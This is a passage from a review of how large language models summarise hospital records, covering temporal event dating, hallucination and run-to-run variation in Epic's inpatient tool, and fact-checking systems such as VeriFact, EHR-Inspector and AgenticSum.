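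The sentence in the invented record attributing the rise in creatinine to the contrast is an example of this. If a summary includes the rise and the CT but omits that sentence, the reader has to guess whether the contrast caused the rise, and the order of the two events in the summary will influence the guess.

The four zeros are weaker evidence than they appear because all four models read summaries by the same writer. The 500-token limit is also very short for a history of several admissions, although doubling it to 1,000 did not remove the general disadvantage of summaries on questions about several visits. The conversations were synthetic and lacked the copied text and contradictions found in real notes. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the results apply to real records.

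### How CliniCIRCA dates events

Zhang and colleagues' system, CliniCIRCA, works out when things happened before it writes anything. It takes a hospital discharge summary and processes it in three stages, each with its own prompt:

1. The model splits the document into atomic facts, which Zhang and colleagues call events. It keeps the order of the document, repeated mentions and negative findings.
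2. The model receives the list, the original document and three known dates: the patient's birth, admission and discharge. It gives every event one of four labels and, where possible, a date. The prompt warns that "a wrong date is worse than a coarse one".
3. The model writes a chronological summary from the dated list. It may look at the original document to clarify wording, but may not take any fact from it that is missing from the list.

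The sentences below illustrate what a doctor might have written in a discharge summary for the invented patient, whose stay ran from 1 to 6 March. The last sentence is an addition to the invented record, which contains nothing that needs the label "indeterminate".

| Sentence in the discharge summary | Label | Date | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "CT with contrast on 1 March showed a 9 mm lung nodule." | Exact | 1 March | The sentence contains the date. |
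| "Two days after admission, creatinine was 2.1." | Approximate | 3 March | The model counts from the admission date. |
| "The patient had a gut bleed during the stay." | Approximate | 1 to 6 March | It happened in hospital, on an unknown day. |
| "Repeat the scan in three months." | Approximate | 6 March | Instructions given at discharge take the discharge date. |
| "The patient takes warfarin at home." | Pre-admission | None | It describes the time before the stay. |
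| "A colleague suggested a hearing test at some point." | Indeterminate | None | No other label fits. |

The label "approximate" applies only to the date. The model uses it for events that it treats as certain but whose dates it had to infer. In the final summary, phrases such as "On", "Approximately on" and "Before admission" show the reader which label applies.

This procedure would correct two of the three faults in the invented summary. The high creatinine would come after the CT instead of before it. Warfarin would appear once as a drug the patient took before admission and once as a drug the team stopped on 4 March, which do not contradict each other.

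The label on the instruction to repeat the scan gives the date of the instruction, not the date the scan is due. The summary would state that the patient was told on about 6 March to repeat the scan in three months, and a reader would again count the three months from discharge.

The rules for the third stage could also remove the kidney injury altogether. They exclude laboratory values, so both creatinine results would be removed, and the injury would remain only if the doctor had named it as a diagnosis. Two clinicians wrote these rules for patients with mental health conditions, and a kidney ward would need different ones.

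### Complete lists with wrong dates

Zhang and colleagues tested the first two stages on 52 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, averaging 1,774 words. All came from admissions with at least one psychiatric diagnosis, though in 23 cases the main problem was medical or surgical. Eleven models processed every document, and an LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the resulting lists from 1 to 5. A score of 5 meant at least 95% of events were right, 4 at least 80%, 3 at least 60% and 2 at least 40%.

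| Model | Completeness | Temporal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.00 | 4.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.00 | 4.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.98 | 4.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.98 | 4.50 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.88 | 4.27 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 5.00 | 4.23 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 4.96 | 3.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.77 | 3.44 |
| MedGemma 27B | 4.98 | 2.67 |
| Phi-4 Mini 3.8B | 3.90 | 2.19 |
| Meditron 3 7B | 3.71 | 2.00 |

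Nine of the eleven models scored at least 4.77 for completeness, but their temporal accuracy ranged from 2.67 to 4.83. MedGemma, a medical model, found nearly every event but dated many of them wrongly. A hospital that tested only for missing facts would have seen almost no difference between MedGemma and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Completeness here measures whether the list contains the events in the document, not whether a summary includes what matters. The score also depends on the judge detecting missing events, which LLM judges do poorly. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, people checked the whole list and found only one missing event in all 52 documents.

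That human review covered all 15,891 events that Gemini 2.5 Pro had extracted and dated, working through each document one fact at a time. Annotators, guided by two psychiatric clinicians, corrected 629 errors, or 4.0% of the events. Of these, 608 were about timing. Most of the other 21 were small changes of meaning, such as making an uncertain statement firmer, and seven were hallucinations.

As with omissions, the rate of timing errors depends greatly on whether it is measured per event or per document. Timing errors affected 3.8% of events, but 50 of the 52 documents had at least one, and the average document had about 12.

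The largest coherent group was 175 facts from before the admission that the model had tied to a date in or around the stay. Of these, 151 were medicines the patient already took at home and 24 were details such as age or sex. A wrong date on a patient's sex is harmless, but a home medicine dated to the admission can look like one the hospital started. A family doctor might then stop it once the illness is over.

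The opposite mistake, recording a problem that began in hospital as pre-admission, can be more serious. One patient in the benchmark had been paralysed for about thirty years and became depressed during a three-week stay, after their breathing got worse. Zhang and colleagues point out that labelling the depression as pre-admission would have hidden that it began in hospital. The invented summary misplaces the kidney injury in the same way.

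### How far the automatic judge can be trusted

The judge found 602 timing errors in Gemini's lists and the human reviewers found 608, but these were not all the same errors. The judge missed 169 of the 175 wrongly dated facts from before admission, and it reported 200 errors that the reviewers did not. Many of those 200 concerned the boundaries of a date range or whether a date was precise enough. The same judge produced the scores in the table above, so a model that often misdated facts from before admission probably scored too high.

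In a separate test of the third stage, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one summary from each of the 52 lists, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, recalibrated for this task, checked the summaries for errors. It flagged 262 possible errors, 257 of them about time. Human annotators upheld 39 of the flags, about one in seven. One summary accounted for 100 of the flags, and the annotators upheld five of those.

Some of the judge's strictness comes from its instructions to mark errors that few readers would notice. Under them, a summary has an error if it puts an exactly dated event and an approximately dated one from the same day under one date, or if it mentions the same date twice when once would do.

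The judge was better at finding which summaries contained errors. It flagged errors in 18 of the 52 summaries, and annotators confirmed at least one flag in 13 of these. It also ranked the summaries by number of errors in roughly the same order as the annotators (a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement). A hospital could use such a judge to decide which summaries a person should check first, but its raw counts would greatly overstate the error rate.

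The 39 confirmed errors are not a full count either, because annotators reviewed only the errors that the judge flagged. The test also does not score sequence. Under its instructions, putting correctly dated groups in the wrong order is not an error. The model was prompted to use chronological order in the third stage and may well have done so, but the scores would be the same if it had not.

### What CliniCIRCA leaves untested

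The third stage worked from lists that people had already corrected. In routine use, nobody would correct the dozen or so timing errors in each list, and many would reach the summary. The 39 errors therefore measure how well Gemini 2.5 Pro turns a correct timeline into prose, not how well the three stages work together.

The input was also much easier than a full record. Each case was a single discharge summary, in which a clinician had already chosen the important events and put most of them into a narrative. CliniCIRCA did not have to resolve a conflict between a decision made on day 4 and a medication list copied forward to day 5. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot reconcile duplicated, conflicting or changing information from several admissions.

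It also did not have to leave much out. The summaries were about 600 words shorter than their sources, a compression ratio of 1.52, compared with 10 for the full hospital stays that Bedi and colleagues studied. Keeping two-thirds of the words leaves room to give every event its own date. A summary that keeps only a tenth has to merge events, which can put them in the wrong order.

Other systems take some dates from outside the text. Kumar, Noroozizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Text Knows What, Tables Know When*, match events in the notes to entries in the structured record, where the software stores a time for each result or order. They tested the method on 20 discharge summaries whose events physicians had dated. Matching would help with the creatinine, which has a database entry, but less with a symptom that a patient only described. Li, Liang and colleagues, in *CliCARE*, turn cancer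 records that cover several years into a network of events before a model summarises them. They give exact times only to whole visits or admissions and record only the order of events within each one, which avoids inventing dates.

Smaller models might make the approach cheaper, but teaching them to date events was harder than teaching them to extract events. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five open models on timelines that CliniCIRCA had produced for 750 other admissions, then tested them against the corrected lists. On a scale from 0 to 1, Mistral-24B's score rose from 0.28 to 0.85 for extracting events, but only from 0.57 to 0.73 for dating them. Gemma4-31B's dating score fell from 0.80 to 0.75.

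Zhang and colleagues compared eleven models within the same procedure. The main gap is that they never gave a model the discharge summary with a single instruction and scored the result in the same way, so the benefit of separate stages is unproven. Kruse and colleagues' models did not improve when a single prompt told them to list events in order before writing. Separate stages clearly require more processing. CliniCIRCA processed about 62,000 tokens per admission in a run of 1,000 admissions, while the average document in the benchmark has about 2,400.

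## Statements that conflict with the record or change between runs

A summary can conflict with the record, for example by giving a wrong date. It can also give a reason that no note contains, contradict itself, or change when the model summarises the same notes again. Comparing the summary with the notes reveals only some of these problems.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

The most familiar of these errors is a statement that conflicts with the record. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, gives an example in which a model wrote that a patient's diabetes medication was to be increased "due to worsening control". According to the record, the doctor raised the dose of metformin because the patient had tolerated the starting dose, and the blood test that would have shown worsening control had not yet been done. Such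 an error is hard to notice because the drug and the increase were real and only the reason was wrong. Clinicians found 11 errors of fact in the models' summaries but labelled only this one a hallucination, so hallucination counts depend partly on which errors raters label as hallucinations.

A summary can also contradict itself, as the invented summary does about warfarin. Few studies score this separately, but in *Accurate discharge summary generation using fine tuned large language models*, trained evaluators rated internal consistency apart from accuracy.

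Sometimes the notes disagree, as when the day 4 note records a decision to stop warfarin but the medication list copied into the day 5 note still includes it. A model could write only "regular medication includes warfarin", which is supported by the newest progress note and consistent with the rest of the summary, but is probably wrong. Eyal Klang of Mount Sinai, a New York health system, told HIT Consultant (2026) that models can treat confident medical language as true even when it is clearly wrong, and a copied medication list contains no wording that signals doubt. A safer summary would report the conflict, with both dates, and leave a clinician to resolve it.

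The fourth kind is a difference between summaries of the same notes, produced with the same prompt. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, favouring likelier words, so one run might mention a lung nodule and the next might leave it out. A doctor who sees only one summary can't tell which of its facts a second run would also include.

### Epic's inpatient summaries at seven hospitals

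Bodanki and colleagues evaluated IP Insights, Epic's tool for summarising inpatient records, at a system of seven hospitals. They measured both hallucinations and variation between runs, and posted a preprint on medRxiv in August 2026. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), an online report on the preprint, the tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 encounters. The report names neither the model nor the prompt, so the results can't be assumed to hold for direct prompting in general.

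Bodanki and colleagues built an automatic detector because there were too many summaries to check by hand. It split each summary into atomic facts and looked for hallucinations among them. They developed it on 30 summaries containing 2,012 facts, compared it with physicians' judgments on another five containing 295, and ran it on the remaining 671. The detector flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 facts in those 671 summaries, or about seven of the 60 facts in an average summary.

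This rate is a share of facts, so it can't be compared directly with the 42% of GPT-4 summaries in which Williams and colleagues found a hallucination, or the 1.47% of note sentences that Asgari and colleagues reported. The Epic summaries averaged seven flags each, so nearly all of them could have at least one.

The detector agreed with the physicians on 286 of the 295 facts (96.95%), but if about 12% of facts are hallucinated, a detector that never flagged anything would still agree with them on 88%. Nine disagreements is also a lot when only about 35 flags are expected. If all nine were false alarms, about a quarter of the flags would be wrong and the true hallucination rate would be nearer 9%. If all nine were hallucinations the detector missed, the true rate would be nearer 15%.

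Even that range assumes that the five summaries are representative of the other 671. The facts in each summary come from one patient's notes, so 295 facts provide much less evidence than 295 independent tests would. A single patient with an unusual illness or badly organised notes could account for a fifth of the sample.

The nearly one in eight facts that Yesil Science describes as "fabricated" may include real events with the wrong date or real drugs with the wrong reason, as in the metformin case. The rate doesn't show how many of the flagged facts could affect a patient's care.

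Bodanki and colleagues also surveyed clinicians, of whom 97.8% found the tool easy to use, but only 46.1% reported using it frequently and 45.3% expected it to make them more efficient. Another 45.9% figure was the share who felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification. Yesil Science presents the answers as a sign of distrust because that share is low, but it is worryingly high if an average summary really contains seven unsupported facts.

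### What 5.8% of the notes means

IP Insights used a mean of 5.8% of the available notes. Yesil Science concludes that the tool was "cherry-picking" the patient's history. The figure means that most notes contributed nothing directly to the summary, so a fact recorded only in those notes could not appear in it.

The same percentage of a patient's notes can contain different amounts of information. For a patient with 200 notes, 5.8% is about 12. If the notes repeat each other as much as those at Penn did, an admission note, the latest progress note and ten consultation notes might contain most of what a doctor needs. But twelve consecutive progress notes by the same author might contain little that isn't in the last one.

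The tool's purpose also matters. *Healthcare Intelligence*, a presentation on Epic's AI products (McGunigal, 2025), lists IP Insights separately from the tool that writes discharge summaries. An Epic spokesperson quoted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) said the company's inpatient and outpatient summaries bring up key information when clinicians review a chart and are used more than 16 million times a month. A doctor catching up on a patient may not need every nursing note, but a discharge summary has to account for the whole stay, so leaving most notes unread would be harder to defend.

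Some of the selection may be by design. The older Epic tool that Kahl and colleagues tested accepted only hospital discharge summaries and physicians' notes from emergency departments and clinics. If a record had many nursing entries, a tool with similar rules would use a small share of the notes, even if it used every note it accepted. IP Insights may follow different rules.

A more useful measure would be the share of important facts in the whole record that appear in the notes the tool selected. If 5.8% of the notes contained 95% of those facts, the selection would be efficient. If they contained only 60%, the summaries would omit the other 40% however well the model summarised the selected notes.

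Unread notes also explain omissions better than they explain hallucinations, since a model that never received a note should leave out its contents rather than invent replacements. Gaps can lead a model to invent content, as in the EHR-MCP case where a model reported antibiotics from its own prompt, but the two percentages from the Epic evaluation don't show that this happened there.

### Generating the same summary twice

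Bodanki and colleagues compared 385 pairs of summaries in which the tool had generated the second to replace the first. The wording was identical in 32.7% of the pairs (about 126), and the meaning was identical in 37.9% (about 146). So only about 20 of the roughly 259 pairs with different wording had the same meaning.

Identical meaning is a strict standard for a long summary, because one extra fact is enough to fail it. If each of 60 facts had a 1.6% chance of changing between runs, independently of the others, the chance that none changed would be 0.984^60, or 38%, about the share that Bodanki and colleagues found. Their result could therefore come from either small changes or large changes in some pairs and none in others. A doctor would want to know which facts changed, because omitting a blood thinner would probably matter more than omitting a normal blood pressure.

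A second summary may also differ because the record has changed, as it should when a nurse files a note or a laboratory returns a result between the two runs. A test of the model's own variation therefore has to use the same record and the same selection of notes for each run.

Variation between runs can help to find hallucinations. The idea is that a model will repeat a fact it has read but is less likely to invent the same detail each time. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that use this idea. Fact-SelfCheck breaks several outputs into small statements and tests whether they agree, and Finch-Zk compares the answers of several models.

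Zeba and colleagues object that agreement between outputs is no substitute for checking the source. If the copied warfarin list is in the newest progress note, for example, every run may wrongly report warfarin as a current drug. Every run may also leave out the nodule.

### How VeriFact checks a summary

To find statements that conflict with the record, a checker has to compare them with the notes. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built a system that does this one fact at a time:

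1. An LLM splits the summary into atomic facts. It does the same with every note in the patient's record and stores those facts with the date and type of the note.
2. For each fact in the summary, the software searches the stored facts for similar meanings and matching words. Another model ranks the results, and the software keeps up to 50.
3. An LLM judge reads the fact beside the retrieved evidence and labels it supported, not supported or not addressed. "Not supported" covers contradictions and statements that are only partly right. "Not addressed" means that the evidence does not mention the matter. The judge also gives a reason.

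VeriFact used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, to split summaries into facts and judge each one. In one of Chung and colleagues' examples, it split a summary for a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct into 30 facts and labelled 27 supported, two not supported and one not addressed. The summary said the man was put on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but the nurses had written that he needed it for a procedure. The model detected this error even though the man did have septic shock and was put on a breathing tube.

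The table shows how this method would probably treat four facts from the invented summary.

| Fact in the summary | Evidence in the record | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| The patient came in with a chest infection. | Admission note, day 1 | Supported |
| The patient came in with acute kidney injury. | Creatinine 1.0 on day 1 and 2.1 on day 3 | Not supported |
| The team stopped warfarin on day 4. | Progress note, day 4 | Supported |
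| Regular medication includes warfarin. | Medication lists, days 1 and 5; decision to stop, day 4 | Supported or not supported |

Whether VeriFact catches the kidney error depends on which facts its search retrieves. If the search returns the high creatinine but not the normal one, the judge has no evidence against the claim. Chung and colleagues found that the number of retrieved facts affected VeriFact's accuracy more than any other setting they varied. Accuracy was still rising at 50 facts, the most their hardware allowed, and searching the patient's whole record worked better than searching only the current admission.

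The conflict between the warfarin statements is harder for VeriFact to detect because it checks each fact separately and could approve both without comparing them. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the system treats everything in the record as true, including outdated text that clinicians have copied and errors that they corrected in later notes. They found that listing dated evidence in chronological order worked no better than listing it by relevance. They suggest that the judge was insensitive to order and time, which a reader needs to resolve the warfarin conflict.

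### Agreement with clinicians

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on hospital courses for 100 MIMIC-III patients. Each patient had one written by a doctor and one by Llama 3.1 70B. The model shortened every note to four sentences or fewer, then merged these short versions in stages, so its hospital courses did not come from a direct prompt. They had a median length of 164 words, compared with 334 for the doctors'.

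Software split the texts into 9,108 atomic facts and, separately, into 4,182 whole sentences. Three clinicians from a group of 25 checked each of the 13,290 statements against the notes and labelled it. The majority label became the reference, and additional physicians settled the 478 cases where all three labels differed.

For model-written text, VeriFact agreed with the reference on 88.8% of atomic facts and 92.7% of sentences. Clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% of atomic facts and 84.7% of sentences. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but they compare its 92.7% agreement on sentences with the clinicians' 88.5% agreement on atomic facts.

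The comparison also favours VeriFact because a majority vote removes some individual mistakes, which makes it easier to agree with than a single clinician. If clinicians make mistakes independently, two who are each right about 94% of the time will agree 88.5% of the time. That 94% is higher than VeriFact's 88.8% on atomic facts. The same rough calculation for sentences gives about 92%, level with VeriFact. The results support the claim that VeriFact comes close to a typical clinician on this kind of text, but not that it is better.

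Agreement was lower for the hospital courses written by doctors. Even after Chung and colleagues merged "not supported" and "not addressed" into one label, VeriFact matched the reference on only 79.2% of atomic facts and 78.5% of sentences. Clinicians using all three labels agreed with each other on only 73.3% of atomic facts and 66.6% of sentences.

Many more statements in the doctors' texts lacked support, but the doctors could have drawn them from sources that VeriFact did not search. They had spoken to the patients and read notes from ordinary wards and clinics. MIMIC-III leaves out those notes and contains notes from intensive care and reports on scans and heart tests. The model had only the notes that VeriFact later searched, which made its statements easier to confirm. Chung and colleagues warn that accuracy may fall in the same way when a clinician edits a model's draft and adds something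 learned at the bedside. A hospital that ran VeriFact after editing could then get alerts about the clinician's most valuable additions.

The clinicians also agreed mostly about correct statements. Among atomic facts from model-written text that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported", agreement was 34.0%. When two clinicians choose one label and the third chooses another, one of the three pairs agrees, or 33%. The three clinicians can therefore rarely have been unanimous that a statement was unsupported, which makes their labels a weaker reference for the statements a hallucination detector is meant to find than for correct ones.

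### Fixed rules instead of a language model

An LLM judge can make mistakes and may give a different verdict when run again on the same summary. Zeba and colleagues therefore built a checker that uses no LLM. It breaks both the summary and the record into short propositions and compares them by fixed rules. The rules cover numbers, negation, timing and whether one statement implies another, and a similarity score measures how close two propositions are in meaning. The same input always gets the same verdict, and a hospital can see which rule produced it.

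Zeba and colleagues tested the checker on 3,786 propositions from 104 summaries based on MIMIC-III. They paired it with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, that they had fine-tuned on discharge summaries. The checker had a precision of 0.89, a recall of 0.82 and an F1 score of 0.86.

These figures do not show whether fixed rules work better than VeriFact, because the two groups used different summaries and F1 is not a rate of agreement. Both measures also depend on what share of the statements are correct. If nine in ten propositions were correct and F1 measured success at identifying the correct ones, a program that approved everything would score 0.95.

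Rule-based checks should work best when the error is a changed number or a missing "no". If a summary gave the day 3 creatinine as 1.2 instead of 2.1, a numerical check could catch it every time. It is harder to compare "contrast probably injured the kidneys" with a note that says "the team attributes the rise to the contrast", because the two share few words and differ in certainty. An LLM judge is better at comparing such paraphrases, but its verdicts are less predictable.

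### Comparing notes with structured tables

A summary that accurately reflects a note will repeat the note's errors. Hospitals can look for some of these errors by comparing notes with the tables in the record that hold prescriptions, laboratory results and vital signs. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Error-Free EHRs*, created a test set for this task from 105 MIMIC-III notes, all written by clinicians before language models were in use. Eight annotators searched the tables for evidence about 8,042 items in the notes, such as drugs, symptoms and test results.

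| Type of note | Items checked | Inconsistent with the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 3,497 | 1,456 (41.6%) |
| Physicians' notes | 2,841 | 453 (15.9%) |
| Nursing notes | 1,704 | 286 (16.8%) |
| All | 8,042 | 2,195 (27.3%) |

The annotators marked an item inconsistent whenever the tables did not support it, so these rates include missing table entries as well as contradictions and are not error rates for clinicians. Discharge summaries describe the whole stay, including days on ordinary wards, where staff may have recorded less in the tables that MIMIC-III contains. This probably explains part of the high inconsistency rate for discharge summaries.

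Kwon and colleagues also built EHR-Inspector, an LLM system that compares notes with the tables. It first divides a note into passages about single events and converts phrases such as "postoperative day 3" into dates. It then finds the items that the tables could contain and sorts them into past, current and planned. It checks only the current items, because the tables normally cover the present stay and an old illness missing from them would wrongly look like an error. Finally, the model searches the tables with software tools and labels each item consistent or inconsistent.

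Earlier systems mostly looked for a matching value or drug name. EHR-Inspector also has to check statements that no single entry can confirm, such as a claim that a patient's condition improved after treatment. Checking that claim requires the time of the treatment and measurements from before and after it. Kwon and colleagues report that EHR-Inspector outperformed CheckEHR, an earlier system, with several language models.

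This approach could settle the warfarin conflict where VeriFact might not. If the prescription table showed that the warfarin order ended on day 4, the copied list on day 5 would contradict it, and the software could flag this to the model or the doctor before either wrote a summary. The tables can also be wrong, since a doctor may tell a patient to stop a drug and forget to cancel the order, but a disagreement would at least prompt someone to check.

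The nodule's size and the advice to repeat the scan appear only in the text of the radiology report, so the tables would be little help in checking them.

### A single true sentence passes

All these methods start from an existing statement and look for evidence about it. Suppose a model summarised the whole invented stay as "The patient came into hospital with a chest infection." VeriFact would find support in the admission note and score the summary 100%. A rule-based checker would also pass it, although the bleed, the kidney injury and the nodule are missing. Chung and colleagues state that VeriFact does not address omissions.

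A hospital that chose between models by this score alone would favour the ones that wrote least, because deleting a doubtful sentence raises the share of supported facts whether the sentence was false or just hard to confirm. In the invented summary, deleting everything about warfarin would remove the contradiction and raise the score, but would leave the family doctor unaware that the patient had bled while taking it.

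Checking whether the model's summary contains the facts in a physician's summary catches some of these losses. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) tests FairSumEval, an evaluator that splits both discharge summaries into facts and looks for each fact in the other summary. A fact that appears only in the physician's version is a possible omission. This works for research, but a hospital that wants a model to write the summary has no physician's version to compare it with. The comparison also misses any fact that both summaries leave out.

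### Errors by the judges

Errors can occur before any judging begins. Chung and colleagues describe a summary sentence that listed several tests, including an ultrasound scan of the heart, and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out. Llama paired them wrongly and produced the claim that the heart scan showed no infection around the eyes, which such a scan can't show. The judge's label for that claim therefore can't be used to assess the original sentence.

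Checking whole sentences avoids this problem, but a sentence that contains one true claim and one false one gets a single label. Sentences are also more likely to be uncheckable. Of those taken from doctors' hospital courses, 19.8% were not checkable statements, often because they were incomplete or vague, compared with 0.4% of the atomic facts from the same texts.

Models differ in how well they split text into facts. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *FactEHR*, compared several models on clinical notes and found that Gemini produced relevant and correct facts, while Llama-3 produced fewer and less consistent ones. The number of facts a model produces also affects published rates. A single hallucinated detail makes up half of the facts if the model splits a sentence into two, but only a fifth if it splits the sentence into five. A different splitter would probably change the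 11.79% for Epic's tool, even for the same summaries.

FairSumEval did better, but on a very small test. Five clinicians each reviewed one discharge summary and rated the extracted facts 4.8 out of 5 on average for faithfulness and completeness. They also agreed with 19 of 20 decisions about whether a fact appeared in the other summary. Unlike real summaries, the test contained equal numbers of matches and non-matches, so the 95% agreement does not predict accuracy in use.

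Judges can also make the same mistakes as the model they check. In the VeriFact test, the same Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into statements and judged those statements. If it misunderstood an abbreviation when writing, it could misunderstand it again when judging. When Bedi and colleagues simulated this problem in CARE, the share of hospital-stay summaries with an unflagged hallucination more than doubled.

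Automated checkers can also raise too many false alarms. Annotators upheld only about one in seven of the errors that an LLM judge flagged in the CliniCIRCA summaries. A doctor who sees six false alarms for every real one may soon stop reading them. VeriFact had a milder form of this problem, since it tended to label statements "not supported" where clinicians chose "not addressed". The two labels call for different actions, because a contradiction needs correcting, but a statement that no note mentions may be new information from the patient.

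WisBusiness' *UW researchers build AI ‘judge’ to grade AI-written patient summaries* (2026) reports that the University of Wisconsin has released its grading tool through Epic's open-source repository, free to any health system. A hospital that adopts such a tool still needs to compare the tool's grades with those of its own clinicians on its own records, because note styles, abbreviations and patients differ between hospitals.

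The clinicians who labelled the VeriFact statements spent 1,618 hours on that comparison, or about two and a half minutes per label. At that pace, one clinician would need nearly two and a half hours to check a 60-fact summary, and about 12 hours to check the 295 facts used to validate the detector in the Epic evaluation. Fifty such summaries would take about 120 hours, which is a lot for one doctor but feasible for a system with seven hospitals.

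## Splitting the summary into smaller tasks

A language model given a direct prompt has to select the important facts, order them, condense them and check the result in one call, and it returns only the finished summary. If the summary omits the lung nodule from the invented record, a developer can't tell whether the model missed the radiology report, classed the nodule as unimportant or cut it to save space, and so doesn't know what to fix.

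Splitting gives these jobs to separate calls and keeps each call's output. One call might list the findings in the notes, another might pick out the important ones, and another might write the paragraph. If the nodule appears among the findings but not among the important ones, selection failed. CliniCIRCA splits the task by building a dated event list before writing. Each task is also narrower, so a model should do it better. But every extra step can lose or distort facts, and later steps often receive only what earlier ones passed on.

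Few developers have checked whether splitting beats a single prompt on the same records, and those who did got mixed results.

### One prompt per topic

*DistillNote* (Oss Boll et al., 2025) summarised 64,734 admission notes from MIMIC-IV in three ways. The notes averaged only 412 words because they were discharge summaries cut down to the sections a doctor could have written at admission.

The one-step method prompted the model directly for a summary of whatever affects diagnosis, treatment and risk. The structured method ran four prompts on the same note, covering the reason for admission, medical history, examination, and social and family background. Each prompt limited the answer to one sentence, and software joined the four sentences. The distilled method gave those four sentences back to a model to merge into a single summary.

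Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, scored the results from 1 to 5. Oss Boll and colleagues also trained models to identify patients with heart failure from the summaries alone. The last row gives the average AUROC, which is the chance that a model ranks a patient with heart failure above one without it. The average AUROC was 0.938 with the full notes.

| Measure | One-step | Structured | Distilled |
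|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 262 | 195 | 87 |
| Relevance | 4.19 | 3.96 | 3.99 |
| Freedom from fabrication | 3.75 | 3.70 | 3.92 |
| Usefulness for decisions | 3.85 | 3.53 | 3.53 |
| Heart failure prediction | 0.927 | 0.921 | 0.900 |

The one-step summaries, produced by the direct prompt, scored best on every measure except fabrication, where the distilled summaries did best. Two clinicians who compared unlabelled pairs of summaries had similar preferences. They made 12 judgments for each pair of methods. They preferred one-step to structured summaries 8 to 4 for relevance and 7 to 5 for usefulness, and one-step to distilled summaries 9 to 3 on both. For fabrication, they preferred structured to one-step summaries 7 to 5, split 6 to 6 between one-step and distilled, and preferred distilled to structured 7 to 5. None of these preferences was statistically significant. Even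 a 9 to 3 split would arise by chance about one time in seven.

Length explains part of the pattern, because a summary three times as long has room for more facts and more unsupported claims. The model also varied, as Phi-4 wrote the one-step and structured summaries and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote the distilled ones. The fairest comparison is therefore between the one-step and structured summaries, where splitting the task brought no gain on any of the automatic measures. The heart failure test shows only that the summaries kept clues to one diagnosis, so they could omit every lung nodule in the dataset without lowering that score much.

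The topic prompts also caused an omission. The medical history prompt told the model to mention ongoing medicines only if they had recently changed, and no other prompt covered them. In the invented record, warfarin is an unchanged regular medicine on day 1, so a model that followed these instructions would leave it out. The merging call could not put it back because it does not receive the note.

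### Draft, check and revise

Another design lets a model write a draft and then repairs it. Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, divide the work as follows:

1. A filter scores the sentences of the source and keeps a fixed share of them.
2. The model writes a draft from the sentences that remain.
3. A detector checks each sentence of the draft in two ways. It measures how much the model drew on the source while writing, and a prompt tests whether the full source explicitly supports the sentence.
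4. The model rewrites the sentences that the detector flagged.
5. A supervisor repeats the check and revision until the scores settle, no new problems appear or the system reaches a set number of rounds.

Piya and Beheshti built the system on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from 2024, and compared it with the same model prompted directly and with seven other systems, including Mistral-7B and the medical model MedAlpaca-7B. One of their two datasets pairs MIMIC-IV notes, averaging 2,267 tokens, with hospital courses written by clinicians. The other has 1,473 conversations between patients and doctors. The table shows how the scores changed as they added components. BLEU-2 measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with the reference.

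| Version | Hospital notes, ROUGE-L | Hospital notes, BLEU-2 | Conversations, ROUGE-L | Conversations, BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 10.7 | 7.2 | 12.5 | 8.1 |
| Filter and draft | 11.3 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 6.1 |
| With revision | 11.4 | 7.9 | 11.2 | 8.9 |
| With revision and supervisor | 21.6 | 12.6 | 25.0 | 15.8 |

The full system roughly doubled the direct prompt's ROUGE-L on both datasets. Filtering alone lowered seven of the eight scores that Piya and Beheshti report for it. Their formula for the filter may be part of the reason. It averages attention weights, which set how much the model uses other words when it processes each word. These weights add up to 1 for every word, so the printed formula scores every sentence exactly 1 and can't rank them. The software presumably uses a different version.

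Nearly all the gain came with the supervisor, which Piya and Beheshti say never edits the text and only decides when to stop. Perhaps the version without the supervisor revised each draft once and the full system revised it several times, but Piya and Beheshti don't explain why a stopping rule would nearly double the overlap with clinicians' wording. The result needs repeating before a hospital relies on it.

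Other measures changed less. On the hospital notes, an LLM judge rated hallucination at 2.11 for the direct prompt and 1.88 for the full system, on a scale where 1 means none. Completeness rose from 3.25 to 3.43, and coherence fell from 4.38 to 3.88. In a survey of 23 people, few with medical degrees, the average severity rating for hallucinations fell from 3.9 to 2.0 across three cases. All three original drafts contained hallucinations, so the survey shows that the system can remove such errors, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

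Revision does little to fix omissions, because the detector checks sentences already in the draft. In one of Piya and Beheshti's examples, a man with major depression had thought of suicide the night before and had a specific plan. The draft left this out and invented a history of car accidents. Revision removed the accidents and improved the hallucination score from 4.2 to 1.8, but the summary still left out the suicide plan. Piya and Beheshti acknowledge that the system does not address "subtle semantic omissions", but this omission is an obvious one. A detector such as OmitEHR could supply the missing facts, though the model would also need the full source, because AgenticSum revises from the filtered sentences.

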